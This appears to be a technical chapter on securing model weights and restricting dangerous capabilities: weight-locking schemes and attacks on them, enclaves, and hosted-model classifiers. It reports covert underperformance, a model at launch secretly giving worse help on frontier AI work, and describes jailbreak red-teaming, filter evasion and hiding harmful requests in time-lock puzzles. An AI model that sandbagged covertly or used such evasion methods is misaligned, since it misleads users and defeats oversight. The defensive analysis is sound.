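A scheme that is secure in the efficient-inference game is also secure in the weight-recovery game, under a condition on costs. To prove this, suppose that an adversary $\mathcal{A}$ can recover the weights. Another adversary, $\mathcal{B}$, can then run $\mathcal{A}$ to get $W$ and compute $\text{Run}(W, x)$, which is the right answer. The condition is that

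$$\text{Cost}(\mathcal{A}) + \text{Cost}(\text{Run}) \ll \text{Cost}(\text{Run}') .$$

If it holds, $\mathcal{B}$ stays within budget and wins whenever $\mathcal{A}$ does, so

$$\text{Adv}^{\text{recovery}}(\mathcal{A}) \le \text{Adv}^{\text{inference}}(\mathcal{B}),$$

where $\text{Adv}$ is the probability of winning. If no affordable $\mathcal{B}$ can win, neither can $\mathcal{A}$.

The condition is quite strict, because it requires recovering all the weights to cost less than computing one slow answer. A real adversary pays for recovery once and then asks many questions. Over $q$ answers, recovery pays off when

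$$q > \frac{\text{Cost}(\mathcal{A})}{\text{Cost}(\text{Run}') - \text{Cost}(\text{Run})} .$$

Yang and colleagues tested their definitions on TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme that slows a model down by up to eight times. It replaces many of the weights with coefficients from a Taylor series, which approximates a function by a sum of powers. For a single weight $w$, the published coefficients have the form

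$$\Theta_m = \frac{w\, g^{(m)}(z)}{m!},$$

where $g^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th derivative of a publicly known function and $z$ is an unknown number. Publishing several coefficients for each weight turned out to be a mistake, because dividing one by another cancels $w$:

$$\frac{a!\,\Theta_a}{b!\,\Theta_b} = \frac{g^{(a)}(z)}{g^{(b)}(z)} .$$

The attacker solves this for $z$ and then calculates $w$. Across six models of up to 13 billion weights, the attack recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1%. It took less than ten minutes on a computer without a graphics processor, and the most expensive run would have cost $0.22 on a rented machine.

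Suppose an answer takes 10 seconds with the original weights and 80 with TaylorMLP, so recovering the weights saves 70 seconds per answer. The longest recovery took 571 seconds, which is longer than one slow answer, so the proof's condition fails. But $571/70$ is about 8.2, so the attack still saves time overall from the ninth answer on.

### A game for misuse

None of the three games covers an adversary who just wants to misuse the model. TaylorMLP could have been perfectly secure in the efficient-inference game, and the adversary would still have received instructions for making a virus, in 80 seconds instead of 10. A release control for dangerous capabilities needs a different game:

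1. The company publishes the locked weights $W'$ and keeps the key from the adversary.
2. The adversary $\mathcal{A}$ receives $W'$ and may spend a budget $B$ on computing power, training data and expert help to build any system they like.
3. The adversary wins if the system scores at least $\tau$ on a test of the restricted capability.

A rich adversary might win this game with any decent model, through no fault of the lock. The fair comparison is with $W_0$, the same model before the private training. The lock's contribution to misuse is

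$$\text{Adv}^{\text{misuse}}(\mathcal{A}) = \Pr[\mathcal{A}(W')\ \text{wins}] - \max_{\mathcal{A}'} \Pr[\mathcal{A}'(W_0)\ \text{wins}],$$

where $\mathcal{A}'$ is any adversary with the same budget. The lock holds if this difference stays below a small $\varepsilon$ for every $\mathcal{A}$ within the budget. The company has to look at the subtracted term as well. If that is already large, the public model is dangerous even with a perfect lock.

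The biography experiment was a small version of this game, because El Feghali and colleagues compared the locked model with the same model before private training and found no difference. Repeating the comparison with a real skill, a larger model and a more inventive attacker would be much more informative.

The game should also cover adversaries who query somebody else's keyed model, perhaps through a hospital account, and train their own copy on the answers. Khan explicitly does not claim that K-OTG resists this attack. Training on one good answer might be enough to unlock a password-locked model.

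### SpanKey and the adversary's head start

*SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) shows how a lock can do well in ordinary tests but badly in the misuse game. It uses a secret matrix to generate keys, which alter the model's internal values while it runs. Training teaches the model to answer correctly when given these keys and to choose a "reject" category when given wrong ones.

Yan assumes that the attacker may have the weights and a few labelled examples but not the secret matrix, and is unusually frank about which attacks work. The table shows the results for a small model that recognises handwritten digits.

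| What the attacker does | What it takes besides the weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of a new model trained on the same examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model without a key | Nothing | 0.9% | Not applicable |
| Keeps only the first layer and trains a new classifier on its output | 50 labelled images | 58.8% | 64.8% |
| Replaces the last layer and fine-tunes | 50 labelled images | 97.9% | 64.8% |
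| Uses a leaked secret matrix | The matrix | 99.2% | Not applicable |

The locked model rejects 99.2% of inputs when an attacker simply runs it, but a short fine-tuning run on 50 images restores nearly all its accuracy. Starting from the locked weights gives 33 percentage points more accuracy than training from scratch on the same images. With 5,000 images, this advantage shrinks to about 2 points, because almost anyone can train a good digit reader from scratch with that much data.

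Fine-tuning worked equally well when Yan retrained only the last layer. The rest of the network could already recognise digits without a key and needed only a new final layer. Although SpanKey's key takes part in the calculation, in practice an attacker can remove the lock much as they could remove a software check.

### What has to stay true

Even a lock with a truly necessary key depends on three assumptions:

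- The key never enters a runtime that the adversary controls.
- No key holder leaks it.
- The public weights give no useful head start towards the locked capability.

The first is hard to satisfy on ordinary computers. To use a Tiered Language Model, the hospital has to rearrange the weights in memory, and an administrator or intruder who can read that memory gets the unlocked model. Comparing that model with the public file would also reveal the key. Hardware that hides keys and memory from the machine's owner could help, but then the lock depends on that hardware.

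The second becomes less plausible with every new customer. Suppose that 200 laboratories hold the key, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking it through theft, carelessness or a disgruntled employee. The chance of at least one leak within a year is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87,$$

or about 87%. To keep it below 10%, the company could have at most 10 such holders, or each of the 200 would need a yearly chance of about 0.05%.

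Personal keys would at least help the company identify who leaked one. But in a Tiered Language Model, everyone at the same access level shares one permutation. El Feghali and colleagues built a version with three levels, each with its own 5% of the weights, but at that rate 20 separate keys would use up the entire model.

If the public weights give the adversary a head start, the adversary doesn't need a leak. The lock then works like the other safeguards in the weights, and its value depends on how hard it is to restore the capability.

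### Why nobody can revoke a published lock

Anthropic could shut out the contractors who got hold of its API key because its servers checked the key at every request. A published model runs without that check. If its key leaks, its developer can train a new version with a new key, but the old key will still unlock every copy of the old version. A lock on a published model therefore fails Kerckhoffs's requirement that people can change the key at will. A permutation key of a few hundred kilobytes is also easy to share.

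The same is true if somebody breaks the method itself. Yang and colleagues point out that a developer who has published a model with TaylorMLP can't easily switch to a better scheme, because the old release remains exposed. A lock therefore has to withstand every attack invented for as long as the capability is dangerous.

The risk of a leak also grows over that period. Even with only 10 key holders, each with a 1% chance of leaking the key per year, the chance of a leak within five years is about 40%. A publisher that locks up licensed medical textbooks might accept this risk, since a leak would only cost it some sales. The risk is far too high for virus design, and the company would do better to keep that capability out of the published file and give the gene-therapy group access to it some other way.

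## Encrypted weights and protected hardware

The company could give the gene-therapy group access by installing the full model at the hospital with its weights encrypted. Only a protected part of the server's hardware can decrypt them. Patient data then stays in the building, and the hospital can run the model but not copy it.

The adversary to plan for is whoever owns or administers that server. They hold the encrypted file, control the operating system and the network, and can physically open the machine. They also write the prompts and the surrounding software. Sealing is meant to keep them from reading the unencrypted weights despite all this access.

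### From the encrypted file to the answer

*CryptoTensors* specifies the file and the request for its key in some detail. The rest depends on the protected hardware, which engineers call a trusted execution environment or enclave. A typical sealed release works like this:

1. The company encrypts the weights. In the *CryptoTensors* format, every weight matrix gets its own random key, and a master key encrypts all of those keys. The file's header stays readable so that ordinary software can index it. The server's owner therefore sees the name and shape of every matrix, which reveals much of the architecture. The hospital and the company both depend on the company keeping two secrets, the master key and the key that signs the header.
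2. The server proves what it is running, a step called attestation. The processor computes a hash $m$ of the software in the enclave and signs a statement, $\text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m, n, pk)$, with a key tied to that chip. Here $n$ is a random number that the company's key service has just chosen, which stops anyone from replaying an old statement, and $pk$ is a public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave. The owner can read or block the statement but can't forge one. The company has to trust the chip's manufacturer. It also has to trust the authors of the software, because a hash identifies a program without showing that it is free of bugs.
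3. The key service checks the statement and sends back the master key, encrypted with $pk$. The owner sees only scrambled traffic. If the signed statement didn't include $pk$, an administrator could forward a genuine statement and collect the key personally. The company has to run this service itself or trust whoever does, and the hospital's administrators are the wrong people.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to the memory chips, so an administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext, though they may still see when the processor uses which addresses. A large model also needs graphics processors (GPUs), which must have a protected mode of their own and an encrypted link to the main processor. All of this hardware belongs to the trusted computing base.
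5. The answer leaves by a single path. The software in the enclave encrypts it for the user who asked and offers no other exit, such as a remote login or a crash report that might contain weights. The owner sees how long the answer is and when it leaves. Anyone whose plug-in runs inside the enclave joins the list of people the company must trust.

The signed header in *CryptoTensors* contains the rules for releasing the decryption key and a pointer to the key that verifies the signature. A well-designed key service would ignore the pointer and use a verification key it already holds. Otherwise an adversary could rewrite the rules, sign them with their own key, and change the pointer to match.

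An encrypted file offers much less protection without an enclave. *CryptoTensors* needs only an ordinary Python program, which decrypts each matrix once and keeps the result in normal memory, where an administrator can copy it. This protects the weights from someone who steals a disk or intercepts the download, but not from the owner of the machine.

The key service also gives the company back some of the control it loses with a published lock. If the software in the enclave has to request a new key every week, the company can end the hospital's access within a week. Key renewal doesn't help once someone has extracted the decrypted weights.

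### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has run a large system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Before the phone sends anything, it checks the server's attestation against a public log of approved software, then encrypts the request so that only servers running that software can read it. The servers delete the data after answering, Apple's administrators have no remote login, and Apple publishes the software so that outsiders can inspect it.

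Apple operates the servers and wants to show users that it can't read their data, whereas the AI company in the hospital case wants to keep its weights from the operator. The mechanism is much the same, but the physical security differs. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when servers arrive at the data centre. Those precautions work because Apple controls the building, but in the hospital case the possible adversary controls it.

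### Attacks on the memory modules

In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each places a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an older type of memory, and Battering RAM used about $50 of parts. TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers, for less than $1,000.

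WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a shortcut in how server chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets from the pattern. The researchers extracted secrets including the keys that Intel chips use to sign attestations.

A stolen attestation key is worse than a leak from one enclave because it lets an adversary sign a false statement that an ordinary computer is a secure enclave. The key service will then send the master key to that unprotected machine. If the service accepts any genuine Intel chip, the adversary can steal the attestation key from a second-hand server bought online instead of from the hospital.

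Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attacks requiring physical access to the memory. The protected mode on Nvidia's GPUs relies partly on the main processor's attestation, and Nvidia pointed to physical security as a way to reduce the risk. These answers are reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own data centres, but they are of little use for a sealed release, where the adversary has physical access to the hardware. In the earlier table of hospital adversaries, even the authorised customer, with a budget of under $1,000, could just about afford the equipment, but their expertise is in biology and would not help much with the soldering.

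A full fix requires chips that encrypt memory differently. For servers already installed, a designer in 2026 should assume that an enclave can stop a remote administrator but not a skilled one with physical access to the machine. The company can improve on that by registering the individual chips it ships, accepting attestations only from those chips, and keeping the servers in a locked cage guarded by someone other than the hospital. With all these measures in place, the arrangement is fairly close to the company hosting the model itself.

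### Protecting part of the model

Running the whole model inside an enclave can be slow or impossible, particularly on phones, whose enclaves have little memory. Some designs therefore hide only a small part of the model and run the rest on ordinary hardware.

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, hide the part of each weight matrix that matters most. They split a matrix $W$ into

$$W = \tilde W + L,$$

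where $L$ contains the few strongest patterns in the matrix, four by default. The phone stores $\tilde W$ openly. The missing part travels in an adapter, which works only with keys from protected hardware. Without the keys, an image generator produced shapeless pictures, and GPT-2, an old language model, wrote little except the letter "a" and quotation marks. With them, both worked as before.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) disguises the filters of image-recognition models. The GPU computes with a mix of altered filters and decoys, and the enclave holds the few numbers needed to combine the results correctly.

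| System | What it hides | Measured cost | What it assumes or excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CryptoTensors* | All the weights, or chosen matrices, until loading | Loading takes 6 to 20 times as long in the serving program vLLM; speed afterwards within 3% | The key service is trustworthy; its protection is out of scope |
| Ahn and colleagues | The strongest patterns in each matrix | 0.2% more time on a smartphone, measured on one block of the model | No physical side channels or leaked keys; no cryptographic guarantee |
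| Zheng and colleagues | The recipe for combining disguised filters | Runs at about 71% of the speed of their unprotected baseline | The enclave is perfectly secure |

The loading delay from whole-file encryption is tolerable. The largest model in the *CryptoTensors* tests, with 32 billion weights, took 112 seconds to load instead of 8. At the same rate, an 810-gigabyte model would take about 23 minutes to load after each restart. These figures exclude the overhead of running the model inside an enclave, which *CryptoTensors* did not measure.

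*LoREnc* adds very little overhead but provides less protection. Ahn and colleagues attacked their own protected image generator by fine-tuning it on 100,000 examples. Its score for matching pictures to captions rose from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original. The attack therefore recovered about three quarters of what the protection took away, though they describe the result as far below the original. Hiding 64 patterns per matrix instead of four cut the recovery to about 41% and raised the extra running time to 28%.

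Splitting a model also creates a problem of its own. If the ordinary processor handles the secret part, the owner can read it there. If the enclave multiplies each input $x$ by a hidden matrix $L$ and hands back $y = Lx$, the owner can collect inputs and outputs and solve for $L$. With $n$ independent inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$, and the matching outputs as the columns of $Y$,

$$L = Y X^{-1}.$$

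For a language model whose internal state is 4,096 numbers wide, each token supplies one input, so about 3,000 words of text could be enough in exact arithmetic. Rounding makes this harder in practice. Zheng and colleagues avoid exposing the true inputs by having the enclave add a random mask $r$ to $x$ before sending it to the GPU. The GPU computes $W(x + r)$, and the enclave subtracts $Wr$, which it computed in advance. The traffic between the enclave and the GPU is one reason the method is slower.

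The paper measures security by dividing the accuracy of the attacker's copy by the accuracy of a copy trained only on the model's answers. The ratio was 2.60 with no protection, 1.14 with an earlier defence called GroupCover and 0.56 with the paper's own method. The real ratio can't be below 1, because an attacker who does worse by studying the disguised weights could ignore them and train on the answers. The paper is also a draft, with a placeholder where one result should be. It covers only small image models and leaves extending the method to the attention layers that language models use for future work.

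### How a public base model helps the attacker

Many private models start as public ones. A hospital supplier might fine-tune an open model on confidential records, which usually changes each weight only slightly. An attacker can download the original model and use its weights to help estimate the private ones.

Suppose a defence shuffles the rows of a weight matrix and multiplies each by a secret number. The attacker sees

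$$\tilde w_i = s_i\, w_{\pi(i)}, \qquad w_j = w_j^{0} + \delta_j,$$

where $\pi$ is the secret shuffle, $s_i$ the secret multiplier, $w_j^0$ a row of the public model and $\delta_j$ the small change from fine-tuning. Cosine similarity measures whether two rows point in the same direction and ignores their size. It is close to 1 for a disguised row and its public original, and usually close to 0 for unrelated rows. The attacker matches each row to its most similar public row, which reveals $\pi$, and then estimates the multiplier as

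$$s_i \approx \frac{\langle \tilde w_i,\, w^0_{\pi(i)} \rangle}{\langle w^0_{\pi(i)},\, w^0_{\pi(i)} \rangle}.$$

Dividing by $s_i$ gives the private row almost exactly. Zheng and colleagues say that earlier work used this kind of similarity to defeat a defence called Soter, and that they intend their decoys and reshuffled filters to prevent such attacks.

If a defence removes part of the model instead of disguising it, the attacker can estimate the missing part from the public version. Against *LoREnc*, they would compute the strongest patterns $L_0$ of the public matrix and use $\tilde W + L_0$. The error is only $L_0 - L$, the amount by which fine-tuning changed those patterns. *CryptoTensors* suggests encrypting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts to save time. That is safe if the unencrypted weights are identical to the public model's. But if fine-tuning changed every matrix and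 the company encrypts a tenth of them, the attacker gets most of the results of the private training without breaking the encryption.

One remedy is to choose the split before training. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TEESlice, which does this so that private training need not affect the exposed part. The paper's own scheme, KeyObf, needs no protected hardware, and users need a key to get correct answers. It relies on authorised users not sharing their keys, so it doesn't address dishonest customers, who are a threat to this kind of release.

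The company in the hospital example has never published its base model, so this attack would need a leaked copy or a closely related public model. The company would still do better to seal the whole model, since the hospital's servers, unlike phones, have enough room for it.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

A sealed release also depends on the mathematics of its encryption and signatures. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI published a joint statement with Anthropic in which each company said it had discovered, while testing its own unreleased models, that some of the cryptographic methods securing online traffic are weaker than people thought. The flaws are in the mathematics, so patching one product won't remove them. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

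The US government had hinted at these findings three days earlier, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum cryptography faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for those systems must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027 and that an executive order had already moved the federal deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030.

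Anthropic had published a different result on 30 November, about a theoretical quantum attack on lattices, the mathematics behind two NIST standards, ML-KEM for setting up shared keys and ML-DSA for signing messages. An independent review described in Eurasia Review's *The NSA’s Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* found that, at the sizes in use, the attack takes much more computation than attacks already known. Anthropic is nevertheless somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. Business Today reports that the two companies called their other discoveries unrelated to the lattice papers.

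Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the affected algorithms or said how much computing power an attack would take. The companies also withheld their testing methods and the dates of the discoveries. The official advice is mainly to replace public-key algorithms, which are used for key exchange and signatures. This suggests that those are the affected algorithms, but outsiders can't confirm it. A designer can still work out how each possible break would affect a sealed release.

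| Cryptography | Its job in a sealed release | What an adversary gains by breaking it | Can the company repair it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | Carries the master key to the enclave | The master key, even from old recorded traffic | For future deliveries only |
| Signature on the file | Protects the header and the rules for releasing the key | The power to write rules that admit any machine | Yes, if the key service stops accepting old signatures |
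| Attestation signature | Identifies a genuine chip and its software | The power to pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave | Perhaps only with new hardware |
| Encryption of the weights | Keeps the file unreadable | The weights | Not for copies already made |

*CryptoTensors* encrypted weights with AES-256 in its tests. AES is a symmetric cipher, and the best known general quantum attack on this version would still take about $2^{128}$ steps. The tests signed the header with Ed25519. A large quantum computer could forge Ed25519 signatures, but the signature scheme can be replaced in software.

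Attestation is harder to update because the signing method may be fixed in the chip. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that the algorithms in hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys on which such checks rest, "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* summarises the agency's list of actions, which includes planning to replace hardware where necessary. Before buying sealed servers for 200 hospitals, a company should ask the manufacturer whether their signing method can be updated.

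### Why ciphertext copied today matters later

An adversary who breaks a key exchange in 2032 can decrypt traffic recorded in 2026, whereas breaking a signature in 2032 would be too late to forge an attestation in 2026. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

In a sealed release, the server's owner has the encrypted weights on disk and can record the network traffic that delivers the master key. If someone later breaks that key exchange, the owner can recover the whole model from the encrypted weights and one recorded session, without attacking the enclave. A company that hosts its model doesn't give its customers the encrypted weights.

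Let $s$ be the number of years the weights must stay secret after the recording, and $z$ the number of years until the adversary can break the key exchange. The recorded copy is safe only if

$$s < z .$$

This condition doesn't depend on when the company upgrades its cryptography. If the company ships a sealed model in December 2026, the virus-design capability stays dangerous for ten years, and the old key exchange fails in 2032, the weights are exposed for the last four of those years. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, but a similar upgrade at the hospital would protect only the keys it receives afterwards.

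The company therefore needs the stronger key exchange from the first delivery. It can use a hybrid, which combines a conventional secret $K_1$ with a post-quantum secret $K_2$ into a session key

$$K = H(K_1, K_2),$$

where $H$ is a function that mixes the two. An adversary has to recover both secrets to find $K$. This covers the undisclosed weaknesses if they affect only the conventional half, and a future advance against lattices if it affects only the other. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, recommended hybrids after reviewing Anthropic's lattice results, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. The hybrid methods to which the NSA points work only with version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, as iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* explains. Alternatively, the company could install a secret key in the server before delivering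 it and use that to encrypt the master key, leaving no public-key exchange to record.

Guessing $z$ is hard while the details are secret. The companies say they have restricted internal access to their findings. But both reportedly have security at or below RAND's level 3, so a state that wants to read ciphertext it has stored might try to steal the method from them.

### Questions a sealed model still answers

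Even a perfect seal doesn't prevent misuse by people authorised to use the model. A member of the gene-therapy group can ask the sealed model for help with a dangerous virus, and it will answer as readily as an unsealed copy would. They can also save thousands of its answers and train another model on them, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge their defence can't rule out.

Sealing can make misuse harder to notice. If patient data never leaves the hospital, the company probably doesn't see the prompts either, so it can't check them for suspicious requests. Any filter has to run at the hospital, on a machine whose administrator might want to remove it. The company can put the filter inside the enclave, where the hash $m$ covers it along with the rest of the software. If the administrator replaces the filter, the hash changes, and the key service does not send the key.

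## Filters and access checks on a hosted model

The company can avoid the problem of a hostile administrator by running the model on its own servers and letting the gene-therapy group use it over the network. The adversary can then send prompts and read answers, but can't remove a filter that runs on somebody else's machine. A host has five main controls over such users:

- Classifiers judge the prompt, the answer or both, and block what looks dangerous.
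- Identity checks establish who a customer is, and so which classifiers apply to them.
- Rate limits cap how much one account can ask for in a given time.
- Review across many requests looks for patterns in stored traffic, such as a weapons project split into harmless-looking questions.
- Revocation ends access for a key, an account or everybody.

All five work only on requests that pass through the provider.

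### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their classifiers and customer vetting, so they show how much these controls can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how Fable 5 blocks hacking. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, which receives the probe's result and makes the final decision. The second check takes more compute, but it runs on only a small part of the traffic.

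After a block in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason code, unless they turn on the fallback.

The blocks cover work on building frontier AI systems and hacking in general, including work that defenders also do. At launch they also covered most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic justified this partly with a test on adeno-associated viruses, a common type of viral vector. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell. That skill would help the hospital's researchers, and it might also help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic later rewrote the biology classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology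 safeguards*, waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

Most sessions the classifiers flag are probably innocent. Suppose they flag 5% of sessions, the upper limit Anthropic gave, and one session in 10,000 is malicious. Even if they catch every malicious session, only 1 in 500 flagged sessions is malicious. At those odds, passing a flagged request to a weaker model makes more sense than closing the account.

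Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block much of the model's ability to write exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit for known Firefox flaws in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A user who triggers the classifiers gets roughly Opus 4.8's performance, but a thief who copied the weights from a server running Fable 5 would get Mythos 5's. The thief would also have fewer restrictions than Mythos 5's approved cybersecurity customers, who had only the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic concedes that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, though it doesn't believe that such states are prioritising this.

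### How testers attacked the classifiers

Before the launch, Anthropic and several outside groups tried to get past the cybersecurity classifiers. They mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks most or all hacking tasks.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two bypasses, each for a single fairly simple task |
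| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier attack | An exploit for a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 |

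Nobody found a universal jailbreak, although the institute made progress towards one. Because none of the bounty's 100,000 attempts succeeded, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success per attempt was below about 3 in 100,000. But this estimate describes the average bounty participant, and a control has to hold against the best attackers. The institute's testers, for example, got further in days than the bounty's participants did in 1,000 hours.

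The bounty was also harder for attackers than a real attack would be, because participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. Most of the outside testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5.

The classifiers don't always trigger immediately. On a set of tasks about exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. 10a Labs also noticed that the classifiers detected a broader pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. This makes them hard to evade with careful wording, but it suggests that an attacker who splits a task across several accounts may reveal too little in any one account to trigger them.

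### The June suspension

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government put export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a scramble inside the White House after Amazon's report. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix or withdraw the model and the chief executive had declined.

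The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so on 12 June it cut off everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Revocation worked immediately, but the company could only single out groups that its customer records identified. A provider that might have to exclude a particular group needs to collect the relevant information beforehand.

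Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. Eight models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it said Amazon's technique had let through only requests within that margin. The comparison with weaker models supports this for the examples in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show what else the technique could have unlocked.

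The dispute was partly about the lack of an agreed measure of severity. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming.

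### Who is using the account

Identity checks usually happen when a customer signs up, but access often depends on a key that somebody can steal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief with the hospital's key would have the hospital's permissions and its good record.

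Reviewing many requests together can catch some of this. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking at many requests over time. To allow such reviews, Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. Any patient details in a hospital's prompts would therefore stay on another company's servers for a month. An adversary who spreads a project over six months may still escape notice, because reviewers can see only a month of it at a time unless they keep notes.

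### What a stolen copy adds

Anthropic accepts that some jailbreaks will succeed. It aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This approach depends on attackers practising on the live service, where each failure leaves a record. An adversary with a copy of the weights can do much of that practice unobserved.

A simple model shows how much this might matter. If each suspicious attempt on the live service has an independent probability $d$ of getting the account closed, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is

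$$(1-d)^n .$$

If an attacker has a $d = 1\%$ chance of losing the account on each attempt, one who needs 500 attempts has a 0.7% chance of keeping it through all of them. An attacker who rehearses on a copy of the model and needs only five live attempts has a 95% chance.

A thief whose copy already answers questions about viruses has little reason to get the same answers from Fable 5. Practicing prompts on the copy is more useful if the thief wants something only the deployed instance can reach, such as the hospital's records, or wants to give a working prompt to people who don't have the weights.

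The thief can observe the same activations that Fable 5's probe reads, but doesn't have the probe. The classifiers, their blocking thresholds, and what the provider knows about each account therefore remain useful secrets after the weights have leaked.

Attackers can learn something about the thresholds from fallback notices, since each one shows that their last attempt looked too suspicious. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Fable 5 at launch gave deliberately worse help with building frontier AI systems without notifying users. Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic switched to a visible refusal or fallback. A provider should assume that attackers will know when they are getting a weaker answer, because honest customers need to be told.

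If the classifiers leak as well, the adversary can rehearse almost the whole path from prompt to answer.

| What the adversary has | What they can rehearse unobserved | What still protects the deployed instance |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Getting past the model's own refusals | Classifiers, thresholds, account checks, review across requests |
| The weights and the classifiers | Getting low scores from the classifiers, without knowing how low is low enough | Thresholds, account checks, review across requests |
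| The weights, classifiers and thresholds | The whole path within one conversation | Account checks, review across requests, and any newer classifiers |

Anthropic doesn't report a test in which attackers had the classifiers, so nobody outside the company can say how much protection it would lose. The loss should be easier to repair than the theft of the main weights. Anthropic trained and deployed its new cybersecurity classifier within three weeks of the June order, and Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its attack to a newer version of the safeguards. Classifiers are therefore closer than the main weights to Kerckhoffs's idea of a secret that people can change at will. However, a replacement trained on the same examples may repeat the old one's mistakes, and the company won't know to replace a leaked classifier unless it discovers the leak. It would be sensible to store the classifiers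 separately from the main weights, under different credentials, so that one break-in doesn't expose both.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Even if every secret stays secret, a filter with much less computing power than the model can fail. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. In the best-known design, the solver has to compute

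$$s = x^{2^t} \bmod N ,$$

where $N$ is the product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, this takes $t$ squarings, one after another, unless the solver knows the primes. The person who made the puzzle does know them and can take a shortcut.

The proof describes an attack in outline:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes $t$ steps to solve.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. Programs that generate text choose many of their words at random, and those choices can carry hidden data.
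3. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the request.
4. The filter runs for far fewer than $t$ steps, so it can't solve the puzzle or even detect that there is one.

Let $G$ be a source of ordinary prompts and $G'$ the source of these disguised ones. For every filter $F$ that is much faster than the model,

$$\Pr[F \text{ blocks a prompt from } G'] \approx \Pr[F \text{ blocks a prompt from } G] .$$

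A filter that stops 99% of the disguised prompts would therefore have to stop about 99% of the ordinary ones too. The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning puzzles for which nobody can find a general shortcut. A fast way to factor $N$ would break the version above, though not necessarily others.

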